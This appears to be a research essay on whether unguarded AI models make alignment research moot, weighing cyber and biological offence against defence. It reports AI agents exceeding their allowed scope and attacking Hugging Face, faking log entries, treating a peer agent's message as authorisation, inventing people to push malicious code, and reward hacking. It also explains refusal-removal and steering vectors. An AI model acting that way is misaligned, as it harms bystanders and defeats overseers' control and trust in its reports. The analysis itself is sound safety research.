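| None | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 40% | 79% |
| 7 months | 20% | 67% |

An attacker who gets the model seven months late finds a fifth of the flaws still open at the fast rate and two-thirds at the slow rate.

The buffer after Mythos Preview was about this long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By November, seven months after the launch, Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot said scored well above Mythos Preview on a test of attacking browser engines. Open-source maintainers had by then patched an eighth of the flaws reported to them. At the fast rate in the table, they would have patched four-fifths. Many of the reports were recent, so the comparison understates the maintainers'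 speed, but they were clearly far slower than the fast rate.

A published patch can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, as in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Defenders therefore have to distribute patches quickly, and Anthropic warns that the patches on its dashboard may not be widely installed.

Besides repairing flaws one at a time, developers can shrink the attack surfaces that Narayanan and colleagues want society to defend. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the developers released a version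 that made about 20 per cent of the code unreachable without logging in. Such a change protects against every flaw in the code it covers, including those that nobody has found and those that attackers are already using.

### Rivals with no lag

A head start protects defenders only against attackers who have to wait for the model. A state that trains its own frontier model, or gets a company's best model on the same day as defenders, has no lag. The first row of the table shows this case, in which every flaw is still open. The NSA, which already uses Mythos, is in this position. An organisation in China is worse off than defenders who have Mythos if it has no access itself, because American spies can search its software with a model that its own staff cannot use.

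The state loses its advantage on each flaw once defenders patch it, because a patch works against every attacker. At the fast rate of repair, the state would lose half of its usable flaws within three months, but that gives it a reason to attack early. It also gets each new model immediately, and each may find flaws that the previous one missed.

Against such a state, defenders need measures that do not depend on finding flaws first, such as removing unnecessary code and monitoring their networks. Monitoring helps because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to move around the network and copy files without being noticed. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, though the tests had no active defenders.

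### Does better AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending at a given level of technology. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to find that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit once it is high enough.

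A small calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with probability *p* of finding any given flaw. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If the defender fixes only one in eight of the flaws it finds, the average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/8).

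| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better searching helps the attacker at first, but once both sides can find most of the flaws, very few remain that only the attacker knows about. If the defender fixes only one in eight, which is roughly the open-source record so far, better searching always helps the attacker. In the model, this holds whenever the defender fixes less than half of what it finds. So for software, the balance depends heavily on how fast people can check, write and install fixes.

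The long-term outlook for software is fairly good. Developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos to do this. Models can also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects the danger to be greatest in the interim, while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

### Systems that are rarely patched

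That interim may be very long for industrial controllers, medical devices and old office equipment, because their owners may be unable to switch them off for an update or the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. Habits can be equally slow to change, and a lead of seven months makes little difference to people who take decades to act. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Experts knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

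Better AI favours those who attack such systems, at least until the owners replace them. Finding flaws does little for defenders if nobody installs the fixes, and attackers can use each published fix as a guide to the flaw it repairs. Owners therefore have to rely on protections around the machine. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, none of which depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Operators can also cut unnecessary internet connections and keep the ability to run the plant by hand.

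Such measures require people and money more than AI, so a small water company may get little from access to Mythos unless somebody also helps it carry them out. Toner suggests a large programme to educate and support infrastructure providers, but thinks their practices may be extremely difficult to change in time.

### Biology

Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than updating software, because a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and administered, and AI mainly speeds up the design. The first covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than the lags that AISI measured in hacking. An attacker would also have to do slow physical work, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that this is a serious obstacle. But the attacker needs to succeed with only one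 pathogen, and can finish preparing before the defenders know which one it is.

A head start in biology is therefore most useful for defences that work against many pathogens. Toner, who stresses that she is no expert in biology, mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, antivirals that act on many viruses, better disease monitoring, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Work on most of these can begin before anyone has a dangerous model. Screening DNA orders mainly hinders attackers who depend on commercial suppliers, and would do less against a state that can make its own DNA.

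Having a stronger model than the attacker also helps defenders less in biology than in a computer network, because they still have to wait for factories to turn the model's vaccine design into doses. For these reasons, biology favours attack more than software does, and a head start of a few months is worth less unless governments use it to build and buy physical defences.

### Can good AI hold off bad AI?

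Some researchers expect defenders to cope even with superintelligence if the defenders have most of it. Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. With its nuclear weapons, North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it between attack, defence and ordinary business. Society stays reasonably safe today because it spends far more on policing and defence than criminals and rogue states spend on attack. He expects the same to hold with AI if aligned systems keep a large enough majority.

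He adds two reasons why attackers would not gain an unlimited advantage. First, large attacks are disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing a thousand in many small attacks. Second, if aligned systems dominate, they should discover dangerous technologies first, leaving time to prepare. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* replied that superintelligence might pack a century of progress into five years and produce many lethal technologies, and that defenders would have to be ready for every one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, their chance of coping with all ten would be only 35 per cent. The commenter agreed that defence is rarely impossible in principle, but said it may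 need more resources than people have at the time, just as nobody in 1825 could have stopped an asteroid.

Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is also doubtful in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He asks whether people who managed to control their AGIs could protect everyone from the AGIs of people who didn't. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. The defenders would also have to respect laws and public opinion, and would hesitate to let their own systems take drastic action, while an out-of-control AGI would not have these constraints.

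Barak's argument depends heavily on the size of the aligned majority. He told commenters that he had in mind a ratio like that between the United States and North Korea, not between the United States and Russia. The argument is fairly reassuring about criminals, poor states and a single escaped AI, but much less so about China or the United States, either of which could put a large share of the world's computing power behind an offensive model. Fear of retaliation may restrain those governments, but that is a different safeguard from a large majority of aligned AI.

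### Trusting the defenders' own AI

Toner's and Barak's strategies both assume that the defenders' AI works for the defenders. That AI also needs dangerous kinds of access. A model that looks for flaws produces a list of unrepaired ones, which would be very useful to an attacker. A model that writes patches changes code that millions of people may run, and one that responds to intrusions may have to shut down parts of a network before anyone can approve it. If OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face in search of test answers, a defensive model with similar behavior could do great damage from inside a hospital's network.

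Less dramatic failures matter too. A model rewarded for each bug report it closes may learn to hide the crash that revealed a flaw instead of fixing the flaw, like the hypothetical model that deleted the error log. The maintainers would then believe the software was safe, but an attacker's model might find the flaw.

Attackers can also target the defensive model itself, for instance by planting instructions in code or emails it has to read. Barak wants AI systems to follow their specifications even when an adversary supplies part of the input, and says nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Another of his commenters worried that AI systems are much more alike than people are, so a failure to align one could be repeated in the rest. If many companies defended themselves with copies of one model, a single trick might work against all of them.

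People can guard against these failures by checking the model's work, but that uses up the head start. Human checking is already the bottleneck for Anthropic's reports. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Given that record, the maintainers can hardly accept a model's findings without reading them, let alone its patches. If models were more reliable, maintainers could spend less time checking and repair more flaws before the attackers catch up.

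## Do the makers of unguarded models need alignment research themselves?

An attacker who hands work to a model depends on it as much as a defender does. An intelligence agency that sends a model into a foreign network wants it to attack the chosen target, leave everything else alone, stop when told and report truthfully on what it did. Removing refusals makes the model willing to start, but whether it then does what the agency wants depends on intent alignment. The main reply to the claim that unguarded models make alignment research moot is therefore that their makers still face a large part of the alignment problem.

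The makers of unguarded models have selfish reasons to need alignment research. A model that strays into a hospital's network can turn a quiet theft into an international crisis. A model that ignores an order to stop may alert the victim to an operation that took years to prepare. If a model falsely reports that it has disabled an air-defence system, pilots may fly within range of one that still works.

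Attackers differ in how much they care about unintended damage. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. An attacker who accepts that much unintended damage can use a model that sometimes hits the wrong targets, and Nielsen's cultist would care little about collateral deaths.

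The reply also fails if today's models already follow orders well enough. Most public evidence on this comes from 2026 hacking tests in which companies and government testers switched off some of the models' guardrails.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test in July 2026 used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model that works on its own over many steps) had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

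OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read that the scoring system would also check their method. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

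An intelligence agency would not want a model that behaves this way. The instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one program, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Yet when the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. One agent hesitated to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. If a message from another copy of the model can override the operator's orders, a message from an enemy might too.

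The agents' records were also unreliable. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An agency that relies on a model's log to learn what happened on a mission would have the same problem.

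OpenAI had reduced the safeguards but not removed them all. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR understands that the research model was not "helpful-only", the industry term for a model trained to comply with every request. Some of its agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading about the agents.

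The agents had unsolvable tasks, large budgets and little reason to give up, which made trouble more likely. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. In later tests, the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT cut the rate at which a model attacked OpenAI's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That result partly undercuts the reply, because a competent military unit could write careful instructions and build similar software.

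But the unit would then be doing alignment work or borrowing it. OpenAI's response to the incident includes rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop, teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and training them to stay within their permissions on long tasks. A unit that breaks into foreign networks would want a model with all this training.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

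Later in July, AISI had an accident of its own. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

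In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

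These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved this way when they had everything they needed. AISI had assumed that alignment training made it unnecessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, so it gave no such instruction. It remains unclear how far the agents treated the people they contacted as real in their reasoning.

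Anyone running a covert operation would worry about how visible this behavior was. Mythos 5 defended its code in public and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment.

### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

AISI then tested OpenAI's models in a simulation, where they could not reach live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the target depends on. With its cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6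 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably did not come from a person. The two older models never asked, so Astra may be easier to supervise in this respect, provided that a person is there to refuse permission.

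Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limit of the results. The rates also depend on both inclination and skill. A weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail, so part of the rise from zero to 29.2 per cent could come from Astra's greater ability. That would still worry an operator, because a more capable model does more damage when it departs from its orders.

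OpenAI, however, considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and its safety overview describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. According to Astra's system card, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding tool, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits this evidence as well.

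Both findings can be true. A model has little reason to attack anyone during everyday programming, whereas AISI gave it a hacking task and removed the filters. A developer can evidently improve a model's average behavior and still leave it unreliable on the tasks an attacker would give it. AISI's test is more relevant to the maker of an offensive model.

Agents can also attack when nobody has asked them to. Irregular set up a network for a fictional company, "MegaCorp", where agents built on standard frontier models did routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations, the agents took offensive action against the network. Cheating also appears to be widespread in hacking tests. In July, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

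### Can training a model to attack make it disloyal?

Training a model for harmful work might damage its obedience in other ways. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. In some it praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

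The team ran two comparisons directly relevant to unguarded models. In the first, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. In the second, they trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it showed far less of the broad misalignment. Removing refusals therefore doesn't seem to cause the effect. It matters more whether the examples show an assistant secretly working against the person it is supposed to help.

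Later work found the effect in other models and other kinds of training. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

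A military hacking model learns to attack other people on its operator's orders. This resembles the classroom examples more than the secret sabotage of a user, so the training may well leave the model loyal. The danger is greater if the training also rewards the model for deceiving whoever checks its work, and hacking exercises offer many chances to do that. This is an inference, since neither study trained a model to attack networks and then measured whether it turned on its operator. If the inference is right, the makers of an offensive model have a practical use for the Anthropic result, which is alignment research.

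### Signs of military demand

DARPA has paid for some alignment work directly. Its AICRAFT project pairs alignment researchers with engineers for short pilot studies. This is only weak evidence of interest, because DARPA exists to fund speculative ideas and the military never uses many of them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence. The department wanted assurance that a model would do what its operator ordered, and Anthropic doubted that Claude could yet do so reliably in autonomous warfare. They disagreed about who should set the model's limits, but neither wanted a model that ignores them.

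Civilian parts of government also fund alignment research. In February 2026, Britain's AISI announced grants to 60 alignment projects and said the scheme's funding totalled £27 million. Britain is funding the work for safety reasons, but anyone can use what the researchers publish.

### Obedience makes a better weapon

If alignment research makes a model stay on target for days, ignore planted instructions and report accurately, it also makes the model a better weapon. A few officers could run hundreds of operations with a dependable model, whereas an erratic one needs skilled staff to watch every operation. Cautious governments may also hold back a model that might attack the wrong country, so better alignment could remove one of the few restraints on them.

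The makers of unguarded models don't necessarily have to do any alignment research themselves. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model keeps most of the instruction-following that its developer trained into it. The reply shows that these makers need intent alignment, but not that they need to advance it.

The makers of unguarded models may already have enough alignment research for some purposes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test AISI reported in December. The test used a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the assigned part of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

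The network was easier than a real one in some ways, because no people were defending it and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the result counts against the view that misalignment will make offensive models useless. The test scored only whether the models reached the target. An attacker who cares only about that can apparently rely on them, even though one of them, GPT-6 Astra, attacked out-of-scope software in AISI's earlier simulation.

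So unreliability is a poor safeguard. It holds back careful governments more than reckless attackers, and when a model acts in ways its operators did not intend, the people it harms may be bystanders, as the staff of Hugging Face were in OpenAI's test. Whether helping attackers control their models would raise or lower the total risk depends on how many attackers there are and what they want to do.

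### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) raise a different objection in *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They argue that the better developers align a model with good values, the easier it may become to align it with bad ones. A model has to distinguish good conduct from bad in order to behave well. Once training has separated that distinction from everything else the model has learned, somebody may be able to reverse it without damaging the model's abilities.

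Their first illustration involves a model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes from a prompt before it answers. Call this list *v*(*x*) for a prompt *x*. For many traits, the state that leads to an answer with the trait differs from the neutral state by roughly the same amount whatever the prompt is:

*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*

Here *c* is called a steering vector. Adding it pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it does the opposite. In West and Aydin's example, the trait is a pro-Putin slant. The more cleanly training has separated slanted answers from the rest, the more accurately *c* captures the slant, and the less adding or subtracting it disturbs anything else.

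The second illustration is the jailbreak. West and Aydin cite research in which a long enough prompt could amplify any tendency to misbehave that remained in a model. Developers would therefore like to reduce that tendency to zero, but doing so sharpens the distinction that a jailbreak exploits. In the third, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite its answers to suit other values. An autocratic state that can't train its own chatbot could use this method to slant the answers of a foreign one.

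The article is an opinion piece, and its use of "may" is justified. Its strongest support is a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the internal state largely controlled whether a model refused, in each of the open models they tested. Abliteration exploits this. The finding shows that people can isolate and remove refusals, but the paradox also requires that a well-aligned model be easier to reverse than a poorly aligned one with the same abilities. Researchers could test this by aligning copies of one model to different degrees and measuring the effort needed to reverse each copy's alignment.

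The paradox also applies unevenly, because a value editor can reverse the slant of an opinion but can't turn a refusal to write an attack program into a working one. Nor would reversing a model's values give a spy agency the assistant it needs. The models in the insecure-code study gave harmful advice to their own users. Building a model that reliably serves its operator while disregarding harm to the victim takes more than reversing its values.

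Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, including West, propose a possible remedy in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025). They compare today's alignment to "lipstick on a pig" because developers add it after the model has acquired most of its skills. They suggest rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I", introducing subjects from simple to complex as a school does, and including moral lessons from the start. A model's knowledge and values might then be much harder to separate.

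The proposal includes no experiment, and it would require rewriting an enormous amount of text. If it worked, it would make a supplier's values even harder to remove, which would hinder people who modify someone else's model and defence ministries that buy one. But a state that trains its own model from scratch could use the same method to train loyalty to the state into it.

### Which research does an unguarded model bypass?

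"Alignment research" covers several kinds of work, and the makers of unguarded models need some kinds more than others. The table covers the case where the maker is a state that wants a precise offensive model.

| Kind of research | Relation to the unguarded model | Use to its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Bypassed | Little, except for limits on their own staff and targets |
| Intent alignment | Needed | Keeps the model on target and responsive to orders |
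| Interpretability | Helpful | Shows how to remove refusals and may reveal hidden limits |
| Evaluation | Partly needed | Shows whether the model is able and obedient before they use it |

Refusal training is the only one of the four that such a state can mostly do without. The state might still use it to stop a junior officer from using the model against the government's own ministers, or to make the model refuse any target that isn't on an approved list.

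Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has already made unguarded models easier to produce through Arditi's finding. A military that buys or steals a model could also use interpretability to look for limits or sabotage that the original developer trained in, though current methods can't guarantee finding them. A simpler, related method is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July test, and the company later found that they would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, which would have given any operator time to stop the run.

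A state can ignore tests of how often its model declines to help criminals, but it would want tests of whether the model reliably follows its intended goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this second kind. AISI placed four models in simulations of a leading AI company, where each worked as a research assistant and had chances to sabotage safety research. The testers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. A commander would count both sabotage and unexpected refusals as failures.

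They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. This matters especially to an attacker, because a model that can tell the difference may stay within its limits in a test but exceed them on a live foreign network.

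## If unguarded models cannot be stopped, what is alignment research still worth?

Even if critics are right that nobody can prevent, restrict or outpace unguarded models, people could still lose control of AI, and alignment research may make that less likely. How much the research is still worth depends on how the danger of losing control combines with the danger from unguarded models.

Let *u* be the chance of a catastrophe from people who use unguarded models. Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control of any model, guarded or not, over the same period. Suppose for now that the two chances are independent, so that one catastrophe makes the other neither more nor less likely. The world then avoids both with probability (1 − *u*)(1 − *m*), and the total risk is:

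1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *m*)

If alignment research lowers *m* to *m*′ and doesn't change *u*, the total risk falls by (1 − *u*)(*m* − *m*′). The table shows this reduction when the research halves *m* from 0.2 to 0.1. These probabilities and all those below are invented.

| *u* | Total risk if *m* is 0.2 | Total risk if *m* is 0.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
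| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The saving shrinks as *u* grows, because the research helps only if unguarded models don't cause a catastrophe anyway. The saving becomes negligible only if *u* is close to 1, *m* was already close to 0, or the research cannot lower *m* at all. The last of these would have nothing to do with unguarded models.

The critics' premises imply that unguarded models will exist and could do catastrophic harm, but not that this harm is almost certain, so they do not make *u* close to 1. A critic could reach a high *u* by considering a longer period, since a 5 per cent chance each year adds up to 92 per cent over 50 years. But alignment research could still delay the first catastrophe. If unguarded models and loss of control each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the average wait for the first one is about 10 years.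 Halving the yearly chance of losing control lengthens the wait to almost 14 years.

The formula also adds no further loss for a second catastrophe. That makes sense if the first kills everyone, but Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so the survivors could still lose a great deal in a second. Unless the first catastrophe also ended AI development, alignment research would be worth more to them than the table suggests.

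### Does the earlier danger cancel the later one?

In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues treat protection against a rogue AI as moot because malicious users will become a threat much sooner. The formula shows how much that order matters. If misuse comes first, people face the rogue AI only if they survive the misuse, which has probability 1 − *u*.

If misuse has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the ten years before a rogue AI becomes possible, the world has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through those years. Alignment research that would otherwise have reduced the risk of a rogue AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points then reduces it by about 6. For that reduction to fall to 1 point, the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe would have to be about 21 per cent. And if the research takes ten years, it would have to start now to be ready for a danger ten years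 away.

The footnote argument is stronger if defences against malicious users also cut *m*, say from 0.2 to 0.02. Alignment research that halved the remaining 0.02 would then save at most 0.01. Someone who thinks defence against people with unguarded models is hopeless can't easily make this argument, unless they expect a rogue AI to be much weaker than a state, perhaps because it has little computing power.

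### Research that changes the risk of misuse

Alignment research may also change *u*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of AGI that does intellectual work much better than people. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with such a system needs it to follow a plan with many steps, which a badly aligned system won't do reliably. Better alignment makes the system more useful to that person, even though it also makes the system less likely to seize power for itself.

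The next table starts from *u* = *m* = 0.2, where the total risk is 0.36, and again assumes that the research cuts *m* to 0.1.

| Effect of the research on misuse | New *u* | New total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it less likely | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Makes it more likely, up to the break-even point | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Makes it more likely still | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The research does net harm if it raises *u* above about 0.29. In general, the break-even value is 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *m*)/(1 − *m*′), and the increase needed to reach it shrinks as the initial *u* rises. If *u* starts at 0.9, an increase of just over one percentage point cancels the benefit. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is very likely therefore has more reason to call alignment research dangerous than moot.

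The effect on *u* depends partly on the kind of research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where a system shares the goals its owners have now, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change with theirs. Dynamic alignment permits longer and more sophisticated misuse, but the owners of a statically aligned system may lose control of it when their goals change. Work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, seems to enable misuse less directly. A very capable system with a lasting goal of resisting misuse might reduce *u*, though its makers would have to want that and get the goal right.

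Whom a group aligns its system with also matters. In theory, an AI aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would not help its owners harm any of them. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can retrain the model can use the techniques that aligned it to give it other goals. Their argument is tentative, because they examine only a few techniques and because systems this capable don't yet exist.

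Alignment research can also backfire without helping a malicious owner. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, all of it to the developer, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for the developer and 1,000 for the world as a whole. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent, the developer's expected loss is 12, more than the benefit, so it doesn't release the model. If research cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the developer's expected loss falls to 2 and it releases the model, but the world's expected loss is 100. At 0.5 per cent, the world's expected loss is 5, less than the benefit.

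Halfway through this progress, then, alignment research has increased the actual danger. More research could get the system past this stage, and so could a regulator who refuses to license the release until the chance is low enough. A regulator has little power over a secret military project, so a defence ministry willing to accept risks on behalf of bystanders could remain at this stage for a long time.

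Guest and colleagues also worry about false reassurance. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved badly in public. Existing training methods could probably have made its behavior less blatant, but they suggest that Microsoft's failure to use them may have been good for the world, since the episode did little harm and taught many people about misalignment. They still call alignment work "extremely valuable" and expect its backers can reduce these problems enough to make it highly beneficial. They advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces risk much more than it makes AI useful, because companies already pay for usefulness.

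### When the two dangers are linked

Misuse and loss of control are probably not fully independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that competition between companies or states encourages reckless development, which makes both more likely. The two catastrophes then tend to occur in the same possible futures, so preventing only one of them does less good.

At one extreme, loss of control causes a catastrophe only in futures where misuse causes one anyway. If *u* and *m* are both 0.2, the total risk is then 0.2 instead of 0.36, and lowering *m* does not reduce it. Alignment research would be moot even though *u* was far from 1. At the other extreme, the two catastrophes never occur in the same future, so the total risk is 0.4 and halving *m* lowers it by the full 0.1.

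A moderate link changes the result much less. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI arms race. With a race, *u* and *m* are each 0.35, and without one they are each 0.05, so both still average 0.2. The total risk is 0.34. Halving *m* in both futures lowers it by about 0.07, almost as much as the 0.08 in the independent case. Preventing the race would lower it by 0.24.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put more weight on social measures that reduce both risks, such as a slower AI race, clearer liability for harm and outside risk assessments before release. They also think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover, because society couldn't restrain a sufficiently powerful AI once somebody released it. If they are right, governance can do more against misuse than against a sudden loss of control, where technical work is harder to replace.

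### How individual efforts add up

The formula treats *m* as a single number that research can lower, but many rival companies and governments influence it. One developer's care may protect everyone or nobody, depending on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined three possibilities, which another economist, Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, later applied to computer systems. Varian illustrates them with a city that needs walls:

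- **Weakest link:** The attackers come over the lowest part of the wall, so safety depends on the builder who does least.
- **Sum:** The strength of the wall depends on the total work of all the builders.
- **Best shot:** The city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so safety depends on the builder who does most.

AI is a weakest-link problem if a single reckless or malicious owner can cause a catastrophe that nobody else can contain. An example would be a pandemic virus that one group could make with an unguarded model and that spread faster than vaccines. Extra refusal training at Anthropic would then be useless as long as the group could download another model that helped just as well. Varian also finds that if some builders find effort more burdensome than others do, weakest-link systems get less reliable as more builders join, because a newcomer may be very reluctant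 to make the effort. This supports limiting the number of groups that have such models.

AI safety is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts if each bit of protection removes a bit of harm. Software security comes closer to this, because each repaired flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to exploit, and a chatbot that refuses to help a criminal at least delays them. The more attackers depend on large amounts of computing power, the more it also matters what share of it careful developers control. If protection adds up in this way, a guardrail on one company's model still has some value even though other models have no guardrails.

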